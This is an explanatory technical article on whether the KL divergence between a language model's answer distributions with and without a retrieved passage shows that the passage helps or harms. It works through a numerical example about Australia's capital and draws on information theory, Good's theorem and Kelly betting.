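# KL divergence between a language model's outputs with and without context as a test of whether the context helps or harms

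## What is compared when a model answers with and without context?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It gives one set of probabilities over answers when it sees only a question, and another when the question follows an encyclopedia passage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures the difference between the two sets as a single number. People who build question-answering systems would like to use that number to tell whether the passage made the answer better or worse.

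KL divergence is appealing because it takes two runs of the model and no answer key. It measures how far the probabilities moved when the context was added, but not whether they moved towards the right answer or away from it.

### The two distributions

Models such as GPT and Claude work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then normalises the logits into probabilities that sum to one, which form the next-token distribution. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

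When the prompt contains only a question, the model's output probabilities depend on the question's wording and the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Parametric knowledge is what the model can answer from those weights alone. It has gaps and goes out of date, so many systems add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds passages relevant to the query and places them in the prompt. If a passage and the model's parametric knowledge favour different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

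The comparison keeps the model and the question fixed and changes only whether the passage is included. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* when they study such conflicts. The without-context distribution, p0, is the model's probabilities without the passage, and the with-context distribution, p1, is its probabilities with the passage. The gap is any measured distance between the two. A third distribution, q, gives the probability that each answer is correct. If a question has one right answer, q assigns that answer a probability of 1. Running the model with and without the passage gives p0 and p1, but not q.

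A long answer has two distributions to compare at every token, one with context and one without, so studies of short answers usually simplify the comparison. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses the distribution over the first token in place of the distribution over whole answers. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the probabilities of the option letters.

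### How a passage can correct, distract or mislead

In a small demonstration in *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding a sentence before the query "The capital of Germany is" shifted the logit of "Berlin". "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised it by 4.8, and "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it by 2.6. "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8. That sentence contains nothing about Germany, but it serves as an example of the task. A sentence about computers performing simulations efficiently, which names no capital, lowered the logit by 2.3, nearly as much as the false sentence about Munich did.

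*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of six small open models on a large set of trivia questions. Llama 3 8B answered 70.8% correctly with no passage and 88.8% with the proper document. Its accuracy fell to 35.8% when another model had replaced the right answer in the document with a wrong one, and to 57.9% when the document belonged to an unrelated question. The effect of unrelated documents varied a good deal between models. Gemma 2 9B lost about 2 points, while Qwen 2.5 3B lost 14. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, reports that irrelevant documents cut factual scores by 30–40%, and that training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%.

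A passage can also mislead without containing anything false. Ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 and supply the figure for 1 January 2016, and the passage is true, closely related and wrong for the question. Wang and colleagues built 959 items of this kind and tested six open models on the questions that each could answer unaided. The true but out-of-scope passage drew the models to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. A false passage supporting the same wrong answer did so in 75.4%. (One model, OLMo-2-13B, pulls the first average up; without it the figure is 20.6%.)

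Commercial models are hardly more resistant to a plain falsehood. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, placed a single contradicting sentence before factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

Instructions can lower accuracy by forbidding the model to use what it already knows. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) used a prompt that required the model to answer only from the context. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no context and a different instruction. Even with ordinary retrieved passages, it was about six percentage points less accurate than with no passages.

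*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often each outcome occurs in ordinary retrieval. It scored the documents collected for 110,000 trivia queries by how much each one changed Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the known answer. About 70,000 documents showed a large positive gain (above 0.5), 150,000 a negative one (below −0.2), and 1.2 million almost none. Because the first two cut-offs were uneven, the ratio of helpful to harmful documents means little. The size of the third group is more informative, since it shows that most of the scored documents barely changed the model's confidence.

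### Entropy, log score and divergence

Four quantities recur in this literature, and all use logarithms. Their unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum is over all possible answers x. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and greatest when all answers are equally likely. It measures the model's uncertainty and does not depend on which answer is correct.

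The log score does depend on the correct answer. If x* is the answer that proves right, then

log score = log p(x*)

The score reaches its maximum of zero when the right answer has a probability of one, and falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The effect of a passage is log p1(x*) − log p0(x*). Liu and colleagues call this difference the contextual log-likelihood gain and, for an answer of several tokens, sum it over the tokens.

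KL divergence compares two distributions a and b:

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) log [a(x) / b(x)]

KL(a‖b) takes the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability in a to its probability in b, then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in a as weights. The result is zero when a and b are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters because the weights come from the first distribution. KL(p1‖p0) gives most weight to the answers that are likely with the passage, so it grows when the passage raises the probability of an answer that was unlikely without it. KL(p0‖p1) gives most weight to the answers that were likely without the passage, so it grows when the passage lowers the probability of one of them.

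Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the dependence on order by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (a + b)/2:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, which makes it convenient for setting thresholds. Other distances can be used, and the choice can affect the result.

### Two passages about Australia

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and we group its answers into Canberra, Sydney, and anything else. Without a passage, the model gives these groups probabilities p0 = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). A true passage that names Canberra changes them to (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and a false passage that names Sydney changes them to (0.05, 0.90, 0.05).

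| | No passage | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sydney | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.949 | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| KL(p1‖p0) (nats) | – | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| KL(p0‖p1) (nats) | – | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| JSD (nats) | – | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| JSD (bits) | – | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Change in log score of Canberra (nats) | – | +0.693 | −2.197 |

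For the true passage, KL(p1‖p0) is the sum of three terms and equals 0.479. Canberra contributes 0.90 × log(0.90/0.45) = 0.624, Sydney contributes 0.05 × log(0.05/0.45) = −0.110, and the rest contributes 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) = −0.035. For the false passage, the Canberra and Sydney terms swap values, so the total is the same. The other equal rows match for the same reason, and any measure that treats the two cities alike would give both passages the same value.

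The last row differs from the others because it tracks only the log probability of Canberra, the right answer. The true passage doubles that probability, which adds log 2, or 0.693. The false passage divides it by nine, a change of −log 9, or −2.197. On this log scale, the false passage does about three times as much harm as the true passage does good, although every measure of the gap is the same for both.

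The two divergences are exactly equal in the example only because p0 is evenly balanced between the two cities, but an unbalanced p0 does not make the divergence a better test of whether a passage helps. Let p0 be (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), so that the model already favours Canberra, and keep the same two p1 distributions. The false passage now has the larger KL(p1‖p0), 0.830 nats against 0.241 for the true one. If p0 favours Sydney by the same amount, the two figures swap. The divergence measures how far the passage moves the model from its starting distribution, and that change is an improvement only if the starting distribution was wrong.

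### Reliance and benefit

Reliance is how strongly the output depends on the context, whether or not the context is right. Benefit is a rise in the log score or accuracy that the context causes, and harm is a fall in either. Some papers, including *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024), call harm "detriment." In the Australia example, the model relies equally on both passages but benefits from only one.

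The literature does not always distinguish a model's reliance on a context from the context's usefulness. Du and colleagues define the "persuasion score" of a context as KL(p1‖p0), which is zero when the context leaves the answer distribution unchanged. The name suits a measure of reliance. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) computes the same divergence for a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, but describes it as a signal of the "usefulness" of retrieved context. By that description, the passage about Sydney is as useful as the passage about Canberra. The older *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) is more careful. It uses KL to compare predictions from longer and shorter contexts, and notes that the divergence measures how the output changes, not how well the model performs.

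Kim (2026) calls this the direction problem in *Entropic Context Shaping* and illustrates it with a question about where the 2021 Super Bowl was played. One passage correctly names Tampa, and another falsely names Glendale. Both passages cause a large shift in the model's output distribution, so a filter that measured only the size of the shift would accept both.

Benchmark results also show that a signal related to the size of a context's effect may not indicate whether the context helps or harms. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested models on benchmark questions preceded by thousands of tokens of meaningless pseudo-words. Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but only because improvements on some questions cancelled losses on others. A model's uncertainty before the text was added correlated modestly with the size of the change on a question (0.21,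 when the researchers used separate samples for the two quantities) and almost not at all with its direction. The study measured changes in correctness, not KL divergence, so its evidence about KL divergence is indirect.

The gap has three main uses. To measure reliance on the source, *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) scores each sentence of an answer with and without the source, to find statements the source does not support. To choose tokens, *AdaCAD* (2024) uses the JSD at each step to measure conflict between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge, and amplifies the passage's influence more when the conflict is greater. To filter passages, *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the entropy of the output with and without each passage and discards passages that reduce it too little.

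Both Australian passages reduce entropy by 0.555 nats, so a filter of that kind would not favor the true one. Yet Song and colleagues report that their filter raised answer quality by 12–20% in a representative setting with several passages per question. A measure that ignores correctness can still help if most passages that make a model more certain are also correct, but it will fail on passages that are persuasive and false.

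The size of a gap does not by itself show whether the context helped or harmed, but knowing the right answer as well is enough. Kim defines a passage's utility as the signed change in the log probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for length. This suits benchmarks and training data, where the answer is known. A deployed system seldom has the right answer, so it must rely on an assumption, such as that retrieved passages are trustworthy, or on a second signal. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) combines JSD with a confidence margin, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens. In the Australia example, that margin rises from 0 to 0.85 with either passage, so it does not distinguish between them.

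## When does the divergence equal the benefit of the context?

We can derive from the log score which assumption makes KL(p1‖p0) measure the context's benefit, and how much the context can worsen predictions when that assumption is false.

### The identity

On one question with the right answer x*, the benefit in log score is log p1(x*) − log p0(x*). Now suppose that the model produces the same p0 and p1 on many similar questions, with the candidate answers in the same roles each time: the city that the passage names, its main rival, and anything else. The right answer will not always be in the same role, and q(x) is the fraction of questions on which it is x. The average benefit is

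E_q[log(p1/p0)] = Σ q(x) log [p1(x) / p0(x)]

Adding and subtracting log q(x) inside the sum splits it into two divergences:

E_q[log(p1/p0)] = KL(q‖p0) − KL(q‖p1)

The first is the model's distance from the truth before it reads the passage, and the second is its distance afterwards. Xu and colleagues also weigh benefit against detriment in RAG by comparing two divergences. The context helps, on average, if it brings the model closer to q. KL(p1‖p0) is nowhere in this formula, but it appears if we write the weights q as p1 + (q − p1):

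E_q[log(p1/p0)] = KL(p1‖p0) + Σ [q(x) − p1(x)] log [p1(x) / p0(x)]

The first term is the expected gain if the model's new probabilities were correct. The second term corrects for errors in those probabilities. It is negative when the passage has mostly raised the probabilities of answers that the model now overrates.

If q = p1, the correction is zero and the benefit is KL(p1‖p0). If q = p0, the benefit is −KL(p0‖p1), so the context harms the prediction by that amount. The Australia example, in which p0 is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and a passage raises the probability of the city it names to 0.90, illustrates both cases. All divergences are in nats.

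| Passage and truth | KL(p1‖p0) | Correction | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Canberra, and Canberra is right | 0.48 | +0.21 | +0.69 |
| Names Sydney, and Canberra is right | 0.48 | −2.68 | −2.20 |
| Many questions, q = p1 | 0.48 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Many questions, q = p0 | 0.48 | −1.23 | −0.75 |

In the third row, the city in the passage is the right answer to 90 of 100 questions, and each of these adds 0.693 to the log score. Its rival is right on 5, each of which subtracts 2.197, and something else is right on the last 5, each of which subtracts 0.693. The average is 0.479. In the fourth row, the counts are 45, 45 and 10, and the average is −0.746, which is −KL(p0‖p1).

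Most real collections of passages fall between these cases. Suppose a search tool returns the true Australian passage some of the time and the false one otherwise. The passages do no net harm only if the tool returns the true one at least 76% of the time. KL(p1‖p0) is 0.479 whatever the mixture, even if every passage is false.

For a single question, q = p1 would require the model to be certain of the right answer. Across a group of questions, it requires a form of calibration, in which answers the model rates at 90% after reading the context are right 90% of the time. Calibration over all questions at once is not enough, because a model might be underconfident when passages agree with it and overconfident when they contradict it, and the two errors could cancel. The divergence tends to be large when passages contradict the model, so a filter based on divergence would select the cases in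 which the model is overconfident. To rule this out, p1 must be calibrated within each group of questions that share both p0 and p1.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction term to detect machine-written text. At each token, the detector runs Falcon-7B twice, once with all the preceding text (p1) and once with only the last token (p0). It measures how much the longer context raised the log probability of the actual next token, then subtracts KL(p1‖p0). The result averages zero for text drawn from p1, and for text from another source it averages the correction term, with that source's distribution as q.

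On three benchmarks, subtracting the KL divergence raised the detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI text above a random human one, by 33 to 36 percentage points. The subtraction could not have helped this much if the benefit of context in real text simply followed the KL divergence.

### A value judged after the fact

Economists have arrived at the case q = p1 by another route. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, ask what a piece of news is worth to someone who must act on it. They take the payoff of the action that is best under the new belief, and subtract the payoff of the action that the person would have chosen under the old one. Both payoffs are averages under the new belief. If the action is to report probabilities and the payoff is the log score, the best report is the belief itself, and the value of the news is

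Σ p1(x) log p1(x) − Σ p1(x) log p0(x) = KL(p1‖p0)

KL(p1‖p0) is the expected benefit of a passage, calculated using the probabilities that the passage has already changed. The passage about Sydney has an expected benefit of 0.479 nats when calculated with the probabilities of the model that has the passage in its context and now favours Sydney.

This viewpoint causes trouble when people use the value as a reward. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) considers human evaluators who score what an AI tells them after reading it, and therefore use their updated beliefs. A scheme that rewards only this immediate value discourages the AI from adding context that would correct a first impression.

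Frankel and Kamenica also work out which measures of information can be the value of news in some decision problem. Such a measure must be zero when the belief does not change, and never negative. The expected total from two sources must also be the same whichever source comes first. For a smooth measure, they show that this last condition holds exactly when the second derivative with respect to the new belief does not depend on the old belief.

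KL(p1‖p0) passes the test because its second derivative in p1(x) is 1/p1(x), which does not depend on the old belief, p0. KL(p0‖p1) fails because its second derivative is p0(x)/p1(x)², which does depend on p0, and Jensen–Shannon divergence fails for the same reason. No true metric, such as the straight-line distance between two distributions, can pass. The measures that fail may still be good measures of how far the belief moved, but they do not equal the value of the news for any decision.

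The same divergence can be useful even when no one takes it to measure benefit. Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, compare a language model's predictions with and without one earlier word. The KL divergence between them is the information the word carries about the rest of the sentence, averaged over the continuations the model expects. They treat this information as a burden on the reader's memory.

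### Averages over all the passages that might arrive

Even an ideal reasoner will sometimes read a misleading passage. The classical theorems on the value of information are about the average over the passages the reasoner might receive.

Let X be the right answer and Y the passage. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a joint distribution over both, which states how probable each passage is under each possible answer. On reading a passage y, the reasoner moves from P(X) to P(X|y), a step called conditioning. The average divergence over all passages is

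Σ P(y) KL(P(X|y)‖P(X)) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y)

H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains after reading, and I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the answer and the passage. The susceptibility score of Du and colleagues is a mutual information of this kind, computed from the model's own probabilities. In *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this expected information gain to describe what a search agent should look for in a query. They point out that the equality holds only on average, because a single search result can raise the entropy but its KL divergence is never negative.

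The equality depends on the possible posteriors averaging to the prior when each is weighted by the probability of its passage, as they must for a Bayesian. The two Australian passages can't satisfy this condition, because each lowers "other" from 0.10 to 0.05 and so no mixture of them averages to p0. That is why each reduces entropy by 0.555 nats but has a KL divergence of 0.479. Suppose a third passage names Melbourne and moves the model to (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), with a divergence of 1.758. If the reasoner expects passages naming Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne in the proportions 8 : 8 : 1, the posteriors average exactly to p0, and the average divergence is 0.555 nats, the same as the reduction in entropy.

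Given those proportions, the reasoner must expect, by Bayes' rule, that if Canberra is the capital, the passage naming Canberra will arrive 94% of the time. Suppose the search tool instead returns the three passages in the proportions 8 : 8 : 1 whatever the truth is. The log score of Canberra then falls by 0.837 nats on average, while the reasoner still expects a gain of 0.555 nats.

### Good's theorem and Kelly's gambler

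In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs. Someone must choose an act a, and can first look at free evidence that will turn out to be one of several items y. Let V(a, y) be the probability of y multiplied by the expected utility of a given y. Then

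- choosing without looking is worth max_a Σ_y V(a, y);
- looking and then choosing is worth Σ_y max_a V(a, y).

The second line can never be smaller than the first, because the person who looks at the evidence can still take the act that was best without it, and each maximum is at least as good as that. The two lines are equal only if one act is best whatever the evidence is. Torsell finds earlier versions of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

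If a right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores none, the reasoner with three possible passages expects 0.45 points without reading a passage. After reading any of the three, its best answer has a 0.90 probability of being right, so reading doubles the expected score. Like the gain of 0.555 nats, this increase is an expectation under the reasoner's own joint distribution, and it does not hold if that distribution is wrong.

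Eleven years before Good, Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, had put a price on evidence in the currency of the log score. His gambler has a private wire that carries the results of baseball games, with some errors, before the bookmaker has them. If the odds reflect probabilities r, a dollar on outcome i returns 1/r(i) dollars. A gambler who spreads all his capital over the outcomes in the proportions b therefore multiplies it by b(i)/r(i) when i wins. With p as the true probabilities, the average growth in the logarithm of his capital is

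Σ p(i) log [b(i) / r(i)] = KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖b)

The lecture notes *Gambling with Side Information* (Tune, 2013) give the growth rate of a gambler's money as the identity from the start of this section, with the bookmaker's probabilities as p0, the gambler's as p1 and the true probabilities as q. In the Australia example, if a bookmaker sets odds from p0, a gambler who bets according to the true passage doubles his money, and one who bets according to the false passage keeps a ninth of it.

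Kelly proved that the wire raises the gambler's maximum growth rate by the mutual information between messages and results. To reach that maximum, the gambler must bet according to the correct probability of each result given each message.

In Kelly's simplest case, all bets are at even money. If 10% of the messages a gambler receives are wrong, the best policy is to stake 80% of the capital each time, and the capital grows by 0.531 bits per bet. If 30% are wrong but the gambler still believes the figure is 10% and stakes 80%, growth falls to −0.103 bits, and the capital shrinks by about 7% per bet. A gambler who knew the true error rate would stake 40% and gain 0.119 bits per bet from the same messages, so the loss comes from trusting a useful source too much.

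### Which premises fail for retrieved text

All these results assume a correct joint model. For RAG, that means knowing how often the search tool would return a given passage if each candidate answer were true. Few people could write down such probabilities for the web, and we cannot tell from p0 and p1 whether a language model's weights encode anything like them.

The evidence must also be described correctly. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first read a summary of the novel's plot. The summary is free, but it spoils the novel. Schwarz argues that Good's proof fails here partly because it treats the reader as learning only who the villain is, when she also learns that she now knows it, and this second fact ruins the suspense.

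A similar mistake is easy to make with retrieved text, by treating what a passage claims as a fact. A model that reads the false Australian passage learns only that a search returned a page naming Sydney as the capital, which is much weaker evidence than learning that Sydney is the capital would be. *Extrapolating Volition* makes this distinction in its own model, where a variable is defined as what an AI reports about some hidden fact, so the AI cannot supply a false value for it.

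The theorems require honest evidence, meaning evidence whose relation to the truth is the one the reasoner assumes. A source that is wrong 30% of the time can still be honest if the reasoner allows for that error rate. Someone who plants a false page changes that relation on purpose. A Bayesian who is 95% sure of a fact should abandon it after reading a contradicting sentence only if that sentence is more than 19 times as likely to appear when the fact is false as when it is true. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contradicting sentence almost every time. That would be reasonable if the context were almost always right, but it leaves the model vulnerable when the context is wrong.

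The last premise is proper updating. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested it in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, using an invented laboratory with eight fictional protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the model the prior probabilities, the exact statistical behaviour of every experiment and the results so far, and asked for the probability of each class. The researchers scored the model by KL(q‖p1), the divergence from the exact Bayesian posterior q to the model's answer p1.

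Without reasoning, all five open models diverged widely from the posterior after a few experiments. They eventually gave the right class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal experimenter would. With reasoning, the three newer models had close to zero divergence. In a harder version that no formula can solve, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal experimenter once it could run code.

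So current models can do the calculation when they can work through it before answering. This result has limited relevance to RAG, because the prompt in these tests specified how reliable each experiment was, and web pages don't include that information. Also, most methods that compute a gap read p0 and p1 directly from the next-token probabilities, which is closer to the condition where the models did badly.

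The theorems require p0 and p1 to come from a single joint distribution, but a gap always compares separate runs, and a model's probabilities may be inconsistent across runs. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability, such as that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to one. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models stated these probabilities in words, so the results don't show whether next-token probabilities are equally inconsistent.

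Researchers can also check for proper updating without an answer key by testing whether the posteriors average back to the prior, which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests this by checking whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction in which the belief will move. If it does, the model is not updating as a Bayesian would. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites earlier experiments on synthetic data in which language models violated the property. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models update more consistently with Bayes' rule.

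Consistency alone would not make the divergence equal the benefit. The reasoner with three possible passages satisfies the martingale property under its own expectations, but it still loses 0.837 nats per question when the passages it receives don't depend on the correct answer.

### What swapping two answers proves

KL divergence fails to detect the harm in the Australia example, and a short argument shows that a large class of other functions of the two distributions would also fail.

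Let s be the operation that swaps the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney. Since p0 gives both cities 0.45, s leaves it unchanged. Applied to the p1 of the true passage, s produces the p1 of the false passage. Now take any measure d that ignores which answer is which, so that renaming the answers in both distributions leaves its value the same. Then

d(p1 true, p0) = d(s(p1 true), s(p0)) = d(p1 false, p0)

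The first equality holds because d does not depend on names, and the second because of how s acts on each distribution. The argument applies to KL divergence in both directions, JSD, the change in entropy, the probability of the top answer and the margin between the top two. It also applies to any combination of them, including a neural network that takes them all as inputs, so combining such signals cannot separate the two passages.

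The proof needs a balanced p0, but a weaker limit applies to any p0. Probabilities sum to one, so if p1 differs from p0, at least one answer has gained probability and at least one has lost it. The context helped if the right answer gained probability and harmed if it lost some. The same two distributions are compatible with either case, so any non-zero gap could accompany a benefit or a harm. A measure that distinguishes answers by name can do better only by using information about which one is likely to be right, such as a second model's answer or the track record of the website that the passage came from.

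### Log score and accuracy

So far benefit has meant a rise in the log score, but people who build question-answering systems more often report accuracy, and the two measures can differ greatly. For a question with two possible answers, the first of which is right, a context that moves the model from (0.49, 0.51) to (0.51, 0.49) changes its top answer from wrong to right, although KL(p1‖p0) is only 0.0008 nats. A context that moves the model from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.95, 0.05) leaves the top answer unchanged, although the divergence is 0.333 nats, about 400 times as large.

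Frankel and Kamenica give a similar example in which a person switches from one action to another when a probability crosses 0.5. Moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4 in their units, but moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing, because the person would have taken the same action at 0.51. The KL divergences of the two moves are nearly equal, at 0.384 and 0.352 nats.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how the system picks its answer. The sudden flip occurs when the system always gives the most probable answer. If it instead samples an answer from the distribution, its expected accuracy is the probability of the right answer, so accuracy and log score rise and fall together, at least on any single question. The small move then adds 2 percentage points to expected accuracy, and the large move adds 35.

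Even then, accuracy can rise over several questions while the average log score falls. Suppose a context raises the probability of the right answer from 0.40 to 0.60 on nine two-answer questions and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.001 on a tenth. If the system always gives its top answer, accuracy rises from 10% to 90%. If it draws answers at random from its distribution, expected accuracy rises from 42% to about 54%. But the average log score falls by 0.275 nats because the system is confidently wrong on the tenth question.

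The appropriate measure depends on how the consequences accumulate. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should ignore the logarithm and put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The log score suits a gambler who stakes whatever his previous bets have left him and can lose nearly all of it on one false message.

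## How is the gap measured, and what do the choices change?

The gap for the same model, question and passage can vary widely depending on how a researcher sets up the comparison. The researcher writes the two prompts, gives both runs the same partial answer, reads the two next-token distributions, computes a distance between them, and combines the distances across the answer.

### Keeping the answer fixed

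The answers in the Australia example are single words. In a longer answer, the runs with and without context may produce different words from the start, and then their later distributions follow different texts. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, which studied translation models that could also use the preceding sentences. In one example, a model produces "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" with context, using the feminine "they", and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" without it, using the masculine. Comparing these sentences word by word would compare the verb "Sont" with the pronoun "Ils".

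They solved this by feeding the with-context translation, token by token, to the model without the context, so that both runs have the same preceding words at every position. After "Sont-", the run with context favours "elles" and the run without it favours "ils", and KL(p1‖p0) measures the difference between their predictions at that position. They flagged a token as context-sensitive if its score was at least one standard deviation above the average for its example. On 650 English–French translations with human annotations, KL found the context-dependent words as well as, or better than, measures that used only the probability of the token produced.

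Some of the flagged tokens are translation errors. One model translated a match score of "26-00" as "26:00", apparently copying the format of a time in the preceding sentence, and the method correctly marked the token as context-sensitive.

*Dehallucinating Parallel Context Extension for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ma, An and colleagues, 2024) applies the same procedure to RAG. The model reads each retrieved document in a separate run and does one more run without a document. Every run includes the answer written so far. For each next token, the system computes KL(p1‖p0) for every document, which Ma and colleagues call the "information increment". It then favors the document with the lowest H(p1) − β KL(p1‖p0), where β is a positive weight. A further term makes it less likely to choose documents that lead the model to refuse.

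The two Australian passages would tie on this score because they have the same entropy and divergence. With 20 documents per question, the system nevertheless averaged 23.9 on a word-overlap score for answers, compared with 16.6 for the same base model reading the documents end to end. Part of that gain came from extra training, which taught the model to refuse when a document was irrelevant.

### Adding up the tokens

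Let P1 and P0 be the distributions over whole answers with and without the passage. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio P1/P0 is a sum over tokens. This gives the chain rule:

KL(P1‖P0) = Σ_t E[KL(p1(·|y_<t) ‖ p0(·|y_<t))]

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and E averages over partial answers drawn from P1. The model with context must therefore generate the shared prefix, because the sum is no longer KL(P1‖P0) if the model without context generates it. Total variation, another measure of the gap, can't be split into a sum over positions in this way. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) give this as the main reason practitioners default to KL in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*.

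Many studies divide the sum by the number of tokens to compare answers of different lengths. Suppose the model answers the question about Australia in a sentence of 20 tokens, and the passage affects only the name of the city, which contributes 0.479 nats. The average is 0.024 nats per token. Another passage makes the wording slightly more formal, which adds 0.03 nats at every token, but does not affect the choice of city. This second passage has the larger average and sum. The maximum over tokens is 0.479 for the first passage and 0.03 for the second, so the maximum is larger for the passage that changed the city.

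Measured gaps are uneven across tokens. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) compared a model's predictions for the same text with and without extra visual context. The divergence was concentrated on objects, spatial labels and numbers, and was close to zero on function words.

*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token correctly and confidently. For 75–80% of the sequences sampled from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough. The study included only tokens that the model predicted well with the full text, which probably favours easy ones. Even so, most of the tokens in an average over ordinary text will be ones for which distant context hardly matters.

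Perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, has the same problem when used to evaluate long-context models. Several studies found that it does not closely track performance on long-context tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a variant called LongPPL, which scores only context-sensitive tokens and tracks that performance closely.

### First token or whole answer?

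Du and colleagues compare distributions over the first token of the answer. The chain rule splits the divergence for the whole answer into one term per token, none of them negative, so the first-token divergence can't exceed the total. It can be far smaller. If the model nearly always begins "The capital of Australia is" whichever passage it reads, the first-token gap is almost zero, even if the passage changes which city it names.

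Instruction-tuned models often have a fixed opening of this kind. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. Forcing the model to start with a much less likely token barely changed how often it reached the right answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers that models went on to write, and found that the two matched poorly for instruction-tuned models, especially where refusals were likely.

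Measuring KL over whole answers avoids this problem, but it can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible strings to sum over. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) starts from the usual estimate, which samples answers from P1 and averages log[P1(y)/P0(y)] over them. This estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, although KL itself never is.

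With the true Australian passage, the log ratio is positive for "Canberra" and negative for every other answer, so one sample in ten is negative. Even an average of 100 samples has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with a true value of 0.479.

Amini and colleagues keep the sampled answers but replace the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at that position. They prove that the new estimate has the same mean and equal or lower variance. In the one-word Australia example, every sample would give exactly 0.479. A researcher who has already run the model on both prompts needs no further runs, provided that the complete next-token distributions are available.

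### Missing probabilities and numerical noise

Some commercial services return log probabilities for only the top few tokens. *HALT* (2026) reports that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *AdaKP* (2026) calculates that a missing 5% could distort an entropy estimate by at most about 0.6 nats for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, which is larger than the whole gap in the Australia example. The possible error in KL has no such limit, because KL depends on the ratio of two probabilities and one of them may be tiny.

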